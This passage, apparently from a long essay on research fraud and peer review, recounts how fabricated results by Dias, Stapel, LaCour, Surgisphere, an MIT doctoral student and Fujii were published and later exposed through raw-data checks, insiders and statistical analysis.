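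The committee thought the procedures themselves needed to change. It wanted editors to identify high-risk papers and examine them more closely, including with better access to the original data. Such papers might report counter-intuitive findings or attract intense media or political attention. The Los Angeles Times article *Raising Science’s bar against fraud* also lists claims of major breakthroughs in climate change and human health, and papers whose authors stood to gain financially. The committee also wanted each author to state their contribution.

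This advice makes sense because it directs the extra checks to papers where a false result could do a lot of harm. But fame and importance don't show that a paper is fabricated. A little-noticed paper on an ordinary drug would escape the extra checks, even if doctors later relied on it. The committee acknowledged that no realistic procedures could be "completely immune to deliberate fraud".

### Ranga Dias's superconductors

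In October 2020, Ranga Dias of the University of Rochester and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that a compound of carbon, sulphur and hydrogen became a superconductor at 288 kelvin, or 15°C. They had squeezed a tiny sample between two diamonds to about 260 gigapascals, roughly 2.6 million times atmospheric pressure. Known superconductors generally have to be kept very cold. One that worked at room temperature and ordinary pressure could carry electricity without loss and make powerful magnets much cheaper to run.

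Physicists expected progress from hydrogen-rich compounds. Theorists had predicted that some would superconduct at unusually high temperatures, and experiments had confirmed several predictions. The theorist Lilia Boeri called this "an amazing success story" in *Physics World*. The magazine had named Dias's result a Breakthrough of the Year for 2020, and *Time* included him in its 2021 list of rising leaders.

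*Nature*'s news team, which works independently of the journal's editors, later obtained referees' reports on Dias's papers. *This has got to be bullshit*, an essay by a co-author of another of Dias's papers, cites the team's investigation as showing that most referees of the 2020 paper had serious concerns and that the editors published it anyway. That means the paper did not pass review easily, but it doesn't mean that most referees wanted it rejected, since referees often raise serious objections to papers they want to see revised.

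Jorge Hirsch, a physicist at the University of California San Diego, doubted the magnetic measurements. A superconductor expels magnetic fields, but the signal from a speck of material between diamonds is small compared with the background from the apparatus. Researchers therefore measure the total and subtract an estimate of the background. Hirsch needed the raw data to check this subtraction, but the authors refused to share it for about a year, according to Undark's *A Potential Triumph in Physics, Dogged by Accusation and Doubt* (2023).

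When the team finally released raw data for one graph, critics argued that it could not have come directly from an experiment and that somebody had calculated it backwards from the published results, as Smithsonian Magazine's *This Breakthrough Could Make Longer-Lasting Batteries and Better Power Grids* explains. *Nature* retracted the paper in September 2022 over how the authors had subtracted the background. All the authors disagreed with the retraction.

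Hirsch had long rejected the standard theory of superconductivity and doubted that hydrogen-rich compounds were superconductors at all. Other physicists therefore had a reason to discount his complaints, but he also had a reason to examine the numbers more closely than they did. Mahoney's referees similarly mentioned an error more often when they disliked a result. Biased readers can be wrong, but they may look harder for evidence that other people can then check.

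### Warnings before the second paper

In March 2023, less than six months after the first retraction, *Nature* published a second claim from Dias's group, that lutetium hydride with some nitrogen became a superconductor at up to 21°C. The claimed pressure was about one gigapascal, far lower than before.

Dirk van der Marel, a Geneva physicist who had worked with Hirsch on the 2020 data, told Scientific American that this was "a great paper" if he ignored the past. It included several different tests of superconductivity, and he praised the amount of data. Agreement between several tests is much more convincing than a single result if the data are genuine, but it means much less if all the tests come from one laboratory and somebody there is willing to alter data.

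The referees of the second paper also had doubts. Only one of the four thought it offered solid proof, according to a summary by the University of Göttingen (2024). *This has got to be bullshit* quotes a referee who urged particular care in the analysis to avoid a "new Schoen affair". The quotation comes from what were said to be the referees' reports, though its author could not confirm that they were authentic.

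Ziemelis, by then *Nature*'s chief physical sciences editor, told Scientific American that the authors had "largely resolved" the referees' questions in later revisions. He said peer review cannot detect whether a paper accurately reflects the research. Dias said his group had shared all its data with the referees, which would be considerably more than most referees see. But a referee can only use files supplied by an author to check whether the paper agrees with them, not to find out what happened at the instrument.

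Other laboratories then tried to make the material, and many reported that it was not a superconductor. Physics World's *Science will suffer if we fail to preserve academic integrity* describes a large number of failed attempts. A group led by Russell Hemley in Chicago reported some support for the claim, but it had tested a sample supplied by Dias's laboratory. As with Schön, people who believed the claim could blame the failures on differences in how the samples were prepared.

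In September 2023, eight of the paper's 11 authors asked *Nature* to retract it, alleging that the data had been manipulated, according to an editor's note on Quanta Magazine's *Room-Temperature Superconductor Discovery Meets With Resistance* (2023). *Nature* retracted it that November. Graduate students had raised concerns earlier, but the university's first three inquiries found no misconduct without interviewing them, Inside Higher Ed reports. A fourth inquiry did interview them. According to the University of Göttingen, the students could not connect the published data with their own measurements.

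This fourth inquiry produced a confidential 124-page report, which became public through a lawsuit in 2024 (Garisto, 2024, *Official investigation reveals how superconductivity physicist faked blockbuster results*). It found that Dias had committed fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. It also found that he had misled his co-authors and journal editors (Nature, *How a physicist faked his blockbuster superconductivity claims*). Dias, who no longer works at Rochester, disputed the findings and sued the university. His responses are among the court papers that McGoron obtained and posted online (McGoron, 2025, *Ranga Dias Lawsuit Files*).

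### What another journal asked its referees

*Physical Review Letters* handled a complaint about Dias differently. In October 2022, James Hamlin of the University of Florida sent Dias and his co-authors a comparison of their 2021 paper on manganese disulphide with data from Dias's doctoral thesis. The thesis data described another material, but after Hamlin rescaled them, three sets matched data in the paper, including a feature that looked like an instrument fault. The journal asked four independent referees to investigate.

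The journal's editors considered the allegation convincingly supported, according to an email quoted in Scientific American's *Controversial Physicist Faces Mounting Accusations of Scientific Misconduct*. The journal retracted the paper in August 2023 with the agreement of all ten authors except Dias.

This result suggests that the referees did not fail for lack of expertise, since physicists had approved the paper and other physicists then found evidence of fabrication in it. The second group had Hamlin's comparison, a specific question and permission to consider misconduct. Its job was also easier, because somebody else had already found the matching curves.

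### The fossil that *Nature* and *Science* declined

"Archaeoraptor" was a fossil from Liaoning, China, that seemed to combine the body of a primitive bird with the tail of a small dinosaur. Many palaeontologists believed birds had evolved from dinosaurs and hoped to find animals with features of both. In 1999, Stephen Czerkas, who ran a dinosaur museum in Utah, bought the fossil at a show in Arizona for $80,000. He and his colleagues planned to describe it in a scientific journal when *National Geographic* announced it to the public.

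Timothy Rowe of the University of Texas scanned the slab with X-rays that summer and concluded that somebody had assembled it from separate pieces. The team submitted a manuscript anyway. *Nature* declined it because *National Geographic*'s deadline left too little time for review. *Science* rejected it after two referees warned that the fossil had been smuggled out of China and altered to raise its price.

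*National Geographic* went ahead with its announcement in November 1999. A month later, Xu Xing, a Chinese palaeontologist, found the matching half of the tail in China, attached to a different animal. The magazine admitted the mistake and commissioned the journalist Lewis Simons to investigate. He reported much of this history in October 2000.

*Nature* deserves only limited credit, because it had refused to rush but had not judged the fossil a fake. The referees at *Science* did better, apparently drawing on their knowledge of the fossil trade as well as on the manuscript. They also had an unusual advantage, because doctored fossils were a familiar problem in Liaoning. A palaeontologist could suspect a dealer of improving a specimen without accusing a colleague of fraud, which makes the suspicion much easier to voice.

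The public knows about these referees' success because a magazine printed the story anyway. If the team had given up after two rejections, "Archaeoraptor" might have been one of the uncounted fabrications that referees catch.

### Careless referees or missing evidence?

The referees mostly did not have the evidence that later proved the fabrication. The table compares the main signs of fabrication with what a referee could have seen.

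| Sign | Could a referee have seen it in the paper? |
|---|---|
| Schön's identical noise in different experiments | Only by comparing it with other papers |
| Schön's two polythiophene curves | Possibly, by rescaling one of them |
| Hwang's duplicated photographs | Only if they were in the version under review |
| Hwang's divided DNA samples | No |
| Dias's inconsistent raw data from 2020 | No, because the authors had not released them |
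| Dias's manganese disulphide curves | Only by comparing them with his thesis |

The polythiophene graph is the strongest evidence that referees were careless. But a referee would have had to wonder whether one curve was a multiple of another, and the committee had the plotted numbers to work with. Donald Levy, who edited the *Journal of Chemical Physics*, told Physics Today that referees must assume good faith, because a paper becomes almost impossible to evaluate once they allow for the possibility of fraud. He was right about an ordinary first review, but the investigation at *Physical Review Letters* suggests that it is possible to evaluate a specific suspicion.

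The editors were more to blame than the referees, especially for Dias's second paper. In the earlier example, where 2% of submissions were fabricated, suspicion was worthwhile only if the benefit of catching one fabrication was a little over three times the harm of one false accusation. If the chance of fabrication is 30% for an author whose last spectacular paper the same journal retracted over its data, the benefit would need to be only about a sixth of the harm, given the same detection and false alarm rates. The 30% is a guess, but an editor didn't need an exact figure to see that this submission was more suspect than most. *Nature* could have asked an independent laboratory to measure a sample before publication, although the result would still have depended on which sample Dias supplied.

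Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate who had worked at Bell Labs, blamed competition between *Nature* and *Science* for Schön's success. He said exciting papers met less scepticism than mundane ones. *Nature*'s editors denied treating Schön's papers differently, and no comparison with similar, duller papers exists to settle the dispute. Emerson's trial gives Anderson's complaint some support, because referees found fewer errors when the result was positive.

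Failed replications alone exposed none of the three, although they made colleagues more willing to believe that something was wrong. Insiders alerted the readers who compared Schön's figures and found the decisive evidence against him. An insider also started the Hwang investigation, and anonymous readers found the duplicates. Hirsch and Hamlin, who worked outside Dias's lab, compared his data, and his students later explained what had happened in the lab. In each case, the people who exposed the work compared the paper with something its referees did not have.

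### What co-authors owe their readers

Co-authors could often have had that evidence. Beasley's committee cleared all of Schön's co-authors of misconduct but found it extremely difficult to judge whether they had acted responsibly. Physicists had no agreed standard for co-authors' responsibility, so the committee worked out a minimal one. It rejected the view that every author is responsible for everything in a paper, and took account of each person's expertise, seniority and part in the work. It left open whether one co-author had done enough.

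Batlogg had recruited Schön and given well-received talks about the results. The committee thought he had acted properly once people raised specific concerns, but questioned whether he should have demanded more proof of such extraordinary claims. Batlogg told a German magazine that a passenger is not to blame when the driver goes through a red light. Sohn replied that Schön was a learner driver and Batlogg was the licensed driver with him. Batlogg later accepted that he shared responsibility for the data and said that the checks he had asked for were not enough.

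Sohn's comparison is fair to Batlogg but not to everyone on the list. Christian Kloc grew pure crystals for Schön and for groups around the world, and said he could not watch each of them make measurements. Goodstein warned that collaborations would collapse if scientists had to watch each other work. A reasonable middle position is that the senior author of an extraordinary claim should see the experiment done at least once, but a specialist who supplied materials doesn't have to. In Schön's case, Batlogg would have had to travel to Konstanz, and several physicists could not understand why he had never gone.

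Some of Dias's co-authors were students whose degrees and careers depended on him, so they could hardly demand his files as Batlogg could have demanded Schön's. *This has got to be bullshit* is by another co-author, who had never met Dias. A colleague had asked Dias to take some measurements for them, and the co-author first learned of the problem from Hamlin's email.

A list of authors doesn't show referees who saw which results. Schön's papers had more than 20 co-authors in total, but none of them had witnessed the most important results. Richard Greene, a physicist at the University of Maryland, told Salon that people accepted the work partly because Batlogg and Bell Labs stood behind it. The contribution statements that Brauman's committee wanted would help a little, since a referee could see that one person had made every measurement, but an author can misdescribe contributions too.

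Records can protect co-authors as well as readers. In 2002, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California fired the physicist Victor Ninov over the supposed discovery of new heavy elements. He had analysed the data largely alone, but the laboratory still had the original files. His colleagues searched them again and could not find the reported events. Bell Labs had no such files for Schön. After dismissing him, it required researchers to archive their computer records and mark changes instead of overwriting the old version.

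## Invented datasets, 2011 to 2026

Schön, Hwang and Dias had to produce what looked like laboratory results, such as a noisy curve or a photograph of cells. A survey or a patient database is easier to invent because it reaches the analyst as a table of numbers. An honest analyst can then do a competent analysis of invented data, since a statistics program handles invented numbers exactly as it handles real ones. In the five cases below, the problem was the source of the data, which referees could not determine from a manuscript.

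### Diederik Stapel's finished data files

Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist at Tilburg University, was famous for simple experiments with striking results. In April 2011 he published a study in *Science* reporting that people rely more on stereotypes in messy surroundings, according to The Scientist's *Dutch Scientist Fired for Faking Data*. Such findings were appealing because they suggested that small changes might remedy racism and sexism, and newspapers and television programmes were glad to report them, according to Longreads' *It Was Too Good to Be True* (2017).

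Stapel would work out a hypothesis with a student or colleague and prepare the questionnaires with them in detail. He then offered to run the experiment himself, at schools or universities where he claimed to have contacts, and later returned with a finished data file for the other person to analyse. At other times he offered an old dataset that he said he had never had time to look at. Scientific American described these methods when the first investigation reported in October 2011. The experiments had not taken place. His co-authors had helped to plan the study and had done the statistics themselves, so they had little reason to think anything was missing.

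Three junior researchers in Stapel's department exposed him. They observed him for months and took their evidence to the head of department in late August 2011, according to *Falende wetenschap* (2012), the joint final report of the Levelt, Noort and Drenth Committees' inquiries at the three universities where he had worked. Three other young researchers had warned faculty managers earlier about irregularities in his datasets, and two professors had noticed data that looked too good to be true. None of those warnings had any effect. Scientific American noted that colleagues often called Stapel's work "too good to be true" as a compliment.

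The committees then went through everything he had published, which they believed nobody had done before with a fraudulent scientist. The interim count was at least 30 articles with invented data, according to the University of Groningen's *Diederik Stapel Report* (2011). The psycholinguist Levelt, who chaired the Tilburg committee, wrote in a letter to *The Psychologist* that the final count was 55 of 137 publications, with serious evidence against another 10. Ten doctoral dissertations also contained fraudulent work. The committees found that none of the co-authors had been complicit.

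The committees' report strongly criticises referees and editors. It found that hardly anyone in the field had noticed the "impossibilities, peculiarities and sloppiness" in Stapel's papers (quoted by BioEdge, a bioethics news site). The committees wrote that referees had often favoured an interesting and elegant story over scientific care. The English version, *Flawed science* (2012), also describes referees who asked authors to leave out experimental conditions in which an expected effect had not appeared.

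Invented data is harder to recognise when referees ask for failed experiments to be left out. Even a real effect does not show up in every experiment. If each experiment has an 80% chance of detecting it, five in a row will all succeed only 33% of the time (0.8⁵), so a long unbroken run of successes should make a referee somewhat suspicious. But if referees persuade honest authors to drop their failures, honest papers have unbroken runs too, and Stapel's papers looked normal beside them.

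Some psychologists thought the committees had been unfair. *The Levelt critique of social psychology is “sloppy science”*, an opinion article in Tilburg's university newspaper, Univers, pointed out that the referees had been judging papers by a star with an unblemished reputation, while the committees already knew that most of the research was fraudulent. This is a good defence of referees who did not suspect fraud, but a weaker one of those who overlooked impossible numbers, because a referee can report an impossible number without explaining how it got there.

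Stapel's reputation and welcome conclusions helped him get through peer review. According to Scientific American's *Strategies to address questionable statistical practices*, he followed the literature closely and proposed hypotheses that fitted what other researchers already expected. He then invented results to match. His control of the data probably mattered more, though nobody can test that now. The person who analysed each file had never met a participant, but the referee assumed that somebody had met them.

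### Michael LaCour's canvassing study

In December 2014 *Science* published a study by Donald Green, a Columbia University professor known for his experiments on political campaigns, and Michael LaCour, a doctoral student at the University of California, Los Angeles. It reported that a conversation of about 20 minutes with a gay canvasser made voters much warmer towards gay people, and that the change lasted more than a year. Many readers welcomed the finding, and Green's reputation gave them a reason to trust it, although LaCour had supplied the data.

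David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, graduate students at Berkeley, admired the study and wanted to extend it. While planning, they were surprised that voters' answers hardly changed between surveys and that an unusually high share of voters had taken part. LaCour reported that over 12% of the people invited had joined and that nearly 90% of those had answered again later. *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)* (Broockman, Kalla and Aronow, 2015) reports that the two students set their doubts aside and went ahead with a pilot study.

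The pilot began on 6 May 2015 and drew far fewer responses than LaCour had reported. On 15 May the students contacted the survey firm they believed he had used, hoping to learn its methods. The firm did not know the project, had never employed the person they asked for, and said it could not do much of the recruitment the paper described. The students went back to the data that day and told Green what they found. Peter Aronow, a political scientist at Yale, joined them on 16 May. Green asked *Science* to retract the paper on 19 May.

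Most of the checks used a "feeling thermometer", a question on which people rate their warmth towards gay men and lesbians from 0 to 100.

The first wave of answers looked like real data, so Broockman suspected that LaCour had taken them from a real survey. The paper mentioned the Cooperative Campaign Analysis Project (CCAP), a 2012 national survey that included the same question. Kalla found a copy of the survey data in the files of an unrelated article. The three then compared the two datasets with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between them in the share of people at or below any point on the scale.

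| Survey compared with LaCour's first wave | Largest gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| CCAP, whole country | 0.9 |
| CCAP, Californians only | 6 |
| Miami, 2015 | 17 |
| American National Election Study, 2000, 2002 and 2004 | 25 to 28 |
| Philadelphia, 2015 | 28 |

A gap of 0.9 points is about what chance would produce between two samples of the same population. LaCour's voters supposedly came from Los Angeles County, many of them referred by acquaintances, so they should not have matched the whole country better than they matched other Californians. The starting answers in his two experiments, which were in different parts of the county, also matched each other.

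For the comparison, Broockman and colleagues counted people in the CCAP who had not answered the question as 50, a common convention. The match depends partly on that choice.

People answer feeling thermometers inconsistently. Someone who answers 70 one month may answer 60 the next without having changed their mind. Yet in the second experiment, among voters not assigned a visit from a canvasser, answers in the first and second waves had a correlation of 0.97. The correlation was even higher in the first experiment, but the critics left that experiment out of this check because an early draft of the paper said that the on-screen slider had started at each person's previous answer.

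The small changes that did occur fit a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, suspiciously closely. None of the 3,160 later answers in this group strayed noticeably from the pattern. In a real survey, somebody would have misread the scale or really changed their mind.

Many people choose exactly 50 when they have no strong opinion. The voters in this group did so in the first wave but almost never afterward.

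| | First wave | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered exactly 50 | 231 of 1,203 | 34 of 1,039 | 23 of 1,055 | 20 of 1,066 |
| Answered exactly 0 | 1 | 38 | 38 | 45 |

Random noise would explain both rows. A random change of +6 moves a person from 50 to 56. A change of −9 would move a person from 4 to −5, which is off the scale, so a program would probably record 0.

The correlations between waves count against another possible explanation, that a new question format after the first wave made people stop choosing 50. A format that raised someone's answer in the second wave should usually raise it again in the third, making those two waves more alike than their shared link to the first wave would make them. If every later answer is instead the first answer plus new random noise, the correlation between two later waves should equal the product of their correlations with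 the first wave. For the second and third waves, that product is 0.972 × 0.959, or 0.932, and the actual correlation was 0.931.

Canvassers never reach everyone on their list, and the people they reach usually differ from the rest. But in LaCour's data, the two groups started with almost the same attitudes. Green had suggested the line of inquiry that led to this comparison.

The critics added normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 8.4 points to the CCAP answers, rounded the results and cut them off at 0 and 100. The test could not distinguish these numbers from LaCour's third wave.

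Broockman and colleagues wrote that no single irregularity proved the data false. The case is so strong because one simple procedure for producing the data accounts for nearly all the irregularities. Finding that procedure required a good guess about which survey LaCour had started from, which general-purpose statistical tests for invented data do not need.

LaCour defended his data in a rebuttal on 29 May, though he admitted lying about some aspects of how he had collected them, according to Discover Magazine's *The Problem With Michael LaCour’s Rebuttal*. *The Unraveling of Michael LaCour* (Bartlett, 2015) reports that he had also claimed $793,000 in research grants and later acknowledged that there were none. The supposed grants had explained how a student could afford a survey on that scale.

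Referees probably could not have run these checks, because the public data file dates from 21 December 2014, after the paper came out. Broockman and Kalla, who were specialists, had the file and had noticed two odd features, but they still assumed for months that the study was sound. After the survey firm's denial, which was a trigger in Levine's terms, they found most of the evidence within two days.

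Broockman and Kalla later ran their own canvassing experiment, and its results gave the method some support, the National Association of Science Writers reported (NASW, 2016). LaCour's conclusion may therefore have been partly right, which would help explain why experts found it believable. This is also a reason not to judge whether somebody did a study by whether its conclusion is true.

### Surgisphere's hospital records

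Surgisphere was an Illinois company whose founder, Sapan Desai, said it held electronic records from hospitals around the world. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, two leading medical journals published papers based on these records. The first, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 1 May 2020, covered 8,910 patients in 169 hospitals. It linked heart disease to a higher risk of death from COVID-19 but found no sign of the harm that some doctors had feared from common blood pressure drugs.

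The second, published in *The Lancet* on 22 May, was much larger, covering 96,032 patients on six continents. It linked the malaria drugs hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine to dangerous heart rhythms and about 30% more deaths. CIDRAP's *Controversy over data in hydroxychloroquine COVID-19 study grows* describes it as the largest study of the drugs in COVID-19 patients up to then. Mandeep Mehra, a well-known heart specialist in Boston, was the lead author of both papers.

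Within days, the World Health Organization paused the hydroxychloroquine part of its Solidarity trial, the British medicines regulator asked researchers to stop recruiting for trials of the drug, and France halted trials and changed its treatment advice. Watson and colleagues (2020) list these decisions in *Concerns regarding the statistical analysis and data integrity*, an open letter to *The Lancet*, and then raise ten objections to the paper.

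James Watson, a statistician at a research unit in Thailand, had first doubted the paper's statistics and sent his concerns to Andrew Gelman, a Columbia University statistician with a widely read blog. A reader then commented on the blog that the paper reported more deaths in Australian hospitals than Australia had recorded. Watson recalled in an interview in the Menzies School of Health Research's *Major research papers retracted over data controversy* that a colleague then asked the big Australian hospitals about Surgisphere, and that none had heard of it.

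Several other figures were hard to believe. The paper implied that Surgisphere's African hospitals had treated nearly 25% of the continent's known COVID-19 patients and recorded 40% of its deaths from the disease, and that they had equipment that could detect a disturbed heartbeat lasting six seconds. The average dose of hydroxychloroquine was 100 mg above what the US drug regulator recommended, although two thirds of the data came from North America.

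One objection used the paper's own confidence intervals, the ranges that express statistical uncertainty. In a study of deaths, the width of this range depends mainly on the number of deaths and shrinks with its square root. Watson's group calculated that a range as narrow as the Australian one would have required about twice as many deaths as the paper reported, so it was roughly 30% too narrow (1 − 1/√2).

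A second open letter, *Expression of concern regarding data integrity and results*, compared the earlier paper with official counts.

| Country | Surgisphere's patients up to 15 March 2020 | Public figures |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 706 in 7 hospitals | No London borough had more than 100 confirmed cases |
| Turkey | 346 in 3 hospitals | 191 confirmed cases in the whole country by 18 March |

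The British patients average about 101 per hospital, at a time when a high proportion of the country's hospital patients were in London. The Turkish figure is impossible if the official count was even roughly right. Official counts missed many infections that spring, but Surgisphere claimed to count patients with a positive laboratory test.

Surgisphere said it had assigned one Asian hospital to Australia by mistake. *The Lancet* printed a correction that also replaced an appendix table in which patients on different continents had looked oddly similar. Watson told *The BMJ* that the correction had dealt with only one of the ten objections. When critics asked for the data, Mehra replied that agreements with hospitals and governments prevented the authors from sharing it.

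Desai's co-authors then tried to arrange an independent audit but could not complete it. They told *The Lancet* that they could no longer vouch for the data, and both journals retracted their papers on 4 June, according to The Scientist's *Lancet Retracts Surgisphere’s Study on Hydroxychloroquine*. The World Health Organization had announced on 3 June that it would resume its trial, according to Offord's *Concerns Build About Surgisphere Corporation’s Dataset*. No outsider has established what the database contained, so some of the records may have been real.

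The size of the *Lancet* study probably did the most to reduce suspicion. A large sample reduces the effects of chance, but it cannot help if the patients did not exist. It also makes the data hard to check, because referees will not contact hundreds of hospitals. Mehra and his academic colleagues could not check the patient records either, because a company held them.

Yet the database's size also gave critics their best evidence. It supposedly held a quarter of a continent's known cases, so its figures had to agree with national totals that anyone could look up online, whereas a few hundred patients from unnamed hospitals would not have contradicted any public statistic. Referees could have made the same comparison, at least where the manuscripts gave figures by country or continent, but this would have been an unusual check, and journals were handling COVID-19 papers very quickly.

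The earlier paper drew no comparable criticism for almost four weeks, although its total for Turkey was as absurd as anything in the later one. The main difference was that the *Lancet* paper had interrupted other people's work. Many who signed the letters ran clinical trials, and some were testing hydroxychloroquine, so they had a reason to look harder, as Hirsch did with Dias's superconductors.

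*The Lancet* changed its rules in September 2020. More than one author must now confirm that they directly accessed and verified the data, and when a company is involved, one of them must not work for it. The journal said it would also use a referee who understands very large datasets for papers based on them. Eric Rubin, the editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, said his journal should have chosen referees able to recognise the problem. The author rule is the more useful change, because it would have obliged Mehra to see the records or say that he had not. It still depends on authors answering truthfully and on the records being what the company says they are.

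### A paper about AI in a materials laboratory

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a second-year doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a paper called *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It supposedly studied a large, unnamed company with more than 1,000 researchers who developed new materials. Toner-Rodgers wrote that the company had given an AI tool to some teams before others, which would let an economist compare them. He reported that teams with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations, according to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*. He also reported that the researchers enjoyed their work less.

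The paper was about AI, but nobody has presented evidence that an AI system fabricated it, so it belongs with the Stapel and LaCour cases rather than with machine-written papers.

Two leading MIT economists praised the doctoral student's paper on AI's productivity benefits. Daron Acemoglu, who had just shared a Nobel prize, called it "fantastic", Futurism reports. David Autor told the *Wall Street Journal* that he was "floored", according to *MIT disavows doctoral student paper on AI’s productivity benefits*. The *Journal*, *Nature* and *The Atlantic* covered the paper. Acemoglu had previously predicted modest economic gains from AI, so his praise probably made the paper more credible to readers who shared his caution.

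A computer scientist with experience of materials science raised doubts about the work with Acemoglu and Autor, who took their concerns to MIT. The university began a confidential review in early February 2025. On 16 May, in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), it said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked the preprint server to mark the paper as withdrawn, because Toner-Rodgers had not withdrawn it when told to, and said he was no longer at MIT. Acemoglu and Autor added that nobody should rely on the findings.

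MIT cited privacy law and did not disclose its review's findings, so less is publicly known about this case than about Stapel's or LaCour's. The university did describe its statement as a way to limit the effects of misconduct, but it has not said whether the company existed or whether Toner-Rodgers invented all or only some of the data.

This case is also little evidence about referees. Toner-Rodgers had submitted the paper to the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, one of the most selective journals in the field, but no journal had published it, and its referees' opinions are not public. Acemoglu and Autor, whom he had thanked in a footnote, were senior members of his department, not referees, and had good reason to assume that a student was telling them the truth.

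People used the paper even though it had not passed peer review. Acemoglu and Autor acknowledged that researchers were already discussing it extensively. In *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted*, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum regretted taking the findings at face value. Many readers presumably relied on the two economists' praise in place of review, much as prize committees had relied on Schön's publications in *Nature*.

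Readers were less skeptical of the paper partly because its conclusion seemed to give people who argued about AI the first detailed figures from a real laboratory. The company's anonymity mattered more. Businesses often let economists use their data only if they aren't named, so the secrecy looked normal, and it left readers with nobody to contact. An economist could judge whether the comparison between teams made sense, but it took somebody who knew materials science to ask whether such a laboratory was plausible.

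### When the researchers are the ones deceived

In April 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against eight people over $10 million worth of fraudulent survey data (*Eight Defendants Indicted in International Conspiracy to Bill $10 Million*). Most of the accused were connected with two market research companies, Op4G in New Hampshire and Slice in Illinois. Clients hired these companies to find suitable people to survey and to collect their answers.

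According to the indictment, three senior people at Op4G decided in 2014 to increase the company's income by making up survey responses. They recruited people they called "ants", who posed as participants and filled in the surveys for a small fee. Daily Research News Online reports that some of the defendants did this themselves and that the operation moved to Slice in 2018. At least three men have pleaded guilty. They include Frank Hayden, one of the three Op4G executives, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Illinois Man Pleads Guilty for Role in International Fraudulent Market Survey Conspiracy*.

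Academics were among the customers. Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a ‘gut punch’ for researchers* (2026) begins with David Victorson, a psychologist at Northwestern University in Chicago. He had first worked with Op4G more than ten years earlier and recently used it for an online survey about meditation, part of a project funded by the National Institutes of Health to create a standard measure of mindfulness. He was finishing several manuscripts when a colleague sent him the prosecutors' announcement.

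Victorson did not know whether his own data were false. They came from the period covered by the indictment, so he discarded them all. "It took years off our lives," he told Retraction Watch. He may have thrown out good answers too, since the company had presumably also supplied genuine participants.

The checks that exposed LaCour might work poorly against this kind of fraud. His later survey waves appear to have come from a formula, which left traces. The ants were people clicking through a questionnaire, so their answers would include ordinary human misreadings and round numbers. A researcher could look for contradictory answers or implausibly fast completion times, but many genuine participants produce those too when they are bored.

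Better access to data would not have helped a referee much, because Victorson had the individual answers and could have handed them over in good faith. *The Lancet*'s new rule would not have helped either, because several authors could have opened the file, checked the analysis and signed the declaration honestly. Broockman and Kalla learned the truth about LaCour's study by contacting a survey firm that had no reason to lie. If Victorson's referees had contacted Op4G, the company would presumably have said it had done the survey.

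## Statistical detection of fabrication and the value of raw data, 2000 to 2025

Broockman and his colleagues exposed LaCour's survey because they had his data file and guessed where its numbers came from. Most readers have only the published averages and percentages. Since 2000, a few researchers have looked for signs of fabrication in those figures. Their best-known success was the case of Yoshitaka Fujii, a Japanese anaesthetist with about 200 papers, but universities and journals took twelve years to act on their first warning about him.

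### The warning about Fujii

Fujii specialised in nausea and vomiting after surgery, and many of his trials tested granisetron, a drug that can cause headaches. In a letter published in *Anesthesia & Analgesia* in 2000, Peter Kranke and two colleagues questioned 47 of his articles. *Retraction of articles written by Dr. Yoshitaka Fujii* (Miller, 2012) reports that they found identical headache rates in every group in 13 trials, and a difference of no more than one patient between groups in eight others.

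If a trial compares two groups of 50 patients and each patient has a 10% chance of a headache, the two groups will have the same number of headaches about 13% of the time. The chance of a match in at least 13 of 21 such trials is about one in three million. Matches are more likely when a side effect is rarer, but even if only 2% of patients had headaches, the chance of that many matches would be about one in 300, without counting the near matches in the other eight trials.

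Kranke's letter called the data "incredibly nice" and said that some "underlying influence" must have produced them, but did not accuse Fujii of inventing anything. According to Tramèr (2013), in *The Fujii story*, editors and referees at leading anaesthesia journals did not want Kranke to say openly that something was wrong. The journal printed a reply from Fujii, which Tramèr says satisfied nobody, and closed the matter. Kranke then pooled 27 granisetron trials, about two thirds of them Fujii's, and showed that the drug worked better in Fujii's trials than in other researchers'. An accompanying editorial suggested that Fujii's patients might simply have had a different risk of vomiting. Christian Apfel, who had signed the original letter, also wrote to the American and Japanese drug regulators and the Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists. He got little or no response, according to Retraction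 Watch's *Major fraud probe of Japanese anesthesiologist Yoshitaka Fujii may challenge retraction record* (2012).

Anaesthesia journals gradually stopped publishing Fujii without saying why. In 2002 a panel of experts met in Florida to write guidelines on nausea after surgery. By then Fujii had been first author of almost 70 randomised trials on the subject, which supposedly included more than 7,200 patients. The panel left out all of these trials and gave no reason. Tramèr, one of the experts, recalls that nobody ever asked about the omission, not even Fujii or the manufacturer of granisetron.

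The specialists suspected Fujii's results, but they mostly protected their own journals and guidelines. Fujii took his papers to journals of surgery, gynaecology and pharmacology, whose referees probably didn't know about the suspicions. People who pooled published trials also kept using his results. In 2012, one group defended including 14 of his trials, partly on the grounds that no journal had retracted them.

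In 2011 Fujii sent the *Canadian Journal of Anesthesia* a paper about the breathing muscles of dogs. Miller, who ran the journal's editorial office, found some of the data implausible and alerted Toho University in Tokyo, where Fujii worked. The university found that the study had no ethics approval and that nobody could prove the data were authentic. It reviewed his other work and dismissed him in February 2012.

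A much larger statistical analysis appeared the following month. John Carlisle, an anaesthetist at a hospital in Torquay, England, had examined 168 of Fujii's trials. For 28 of the 33 variables he checked, chance would rarely produce the pattern across the trials. The probabilities ranged from one in 25 to less than one in 10³³. Carlisle himself had been slow to see the problem. A review he co-wrote in 2006 cited 69 of Fujii's papers, although it warned that the benefit of granisetron looked exaggerated. Carlisle (2012) now argued that researchers should exclude Fujii's data when pooling trials.

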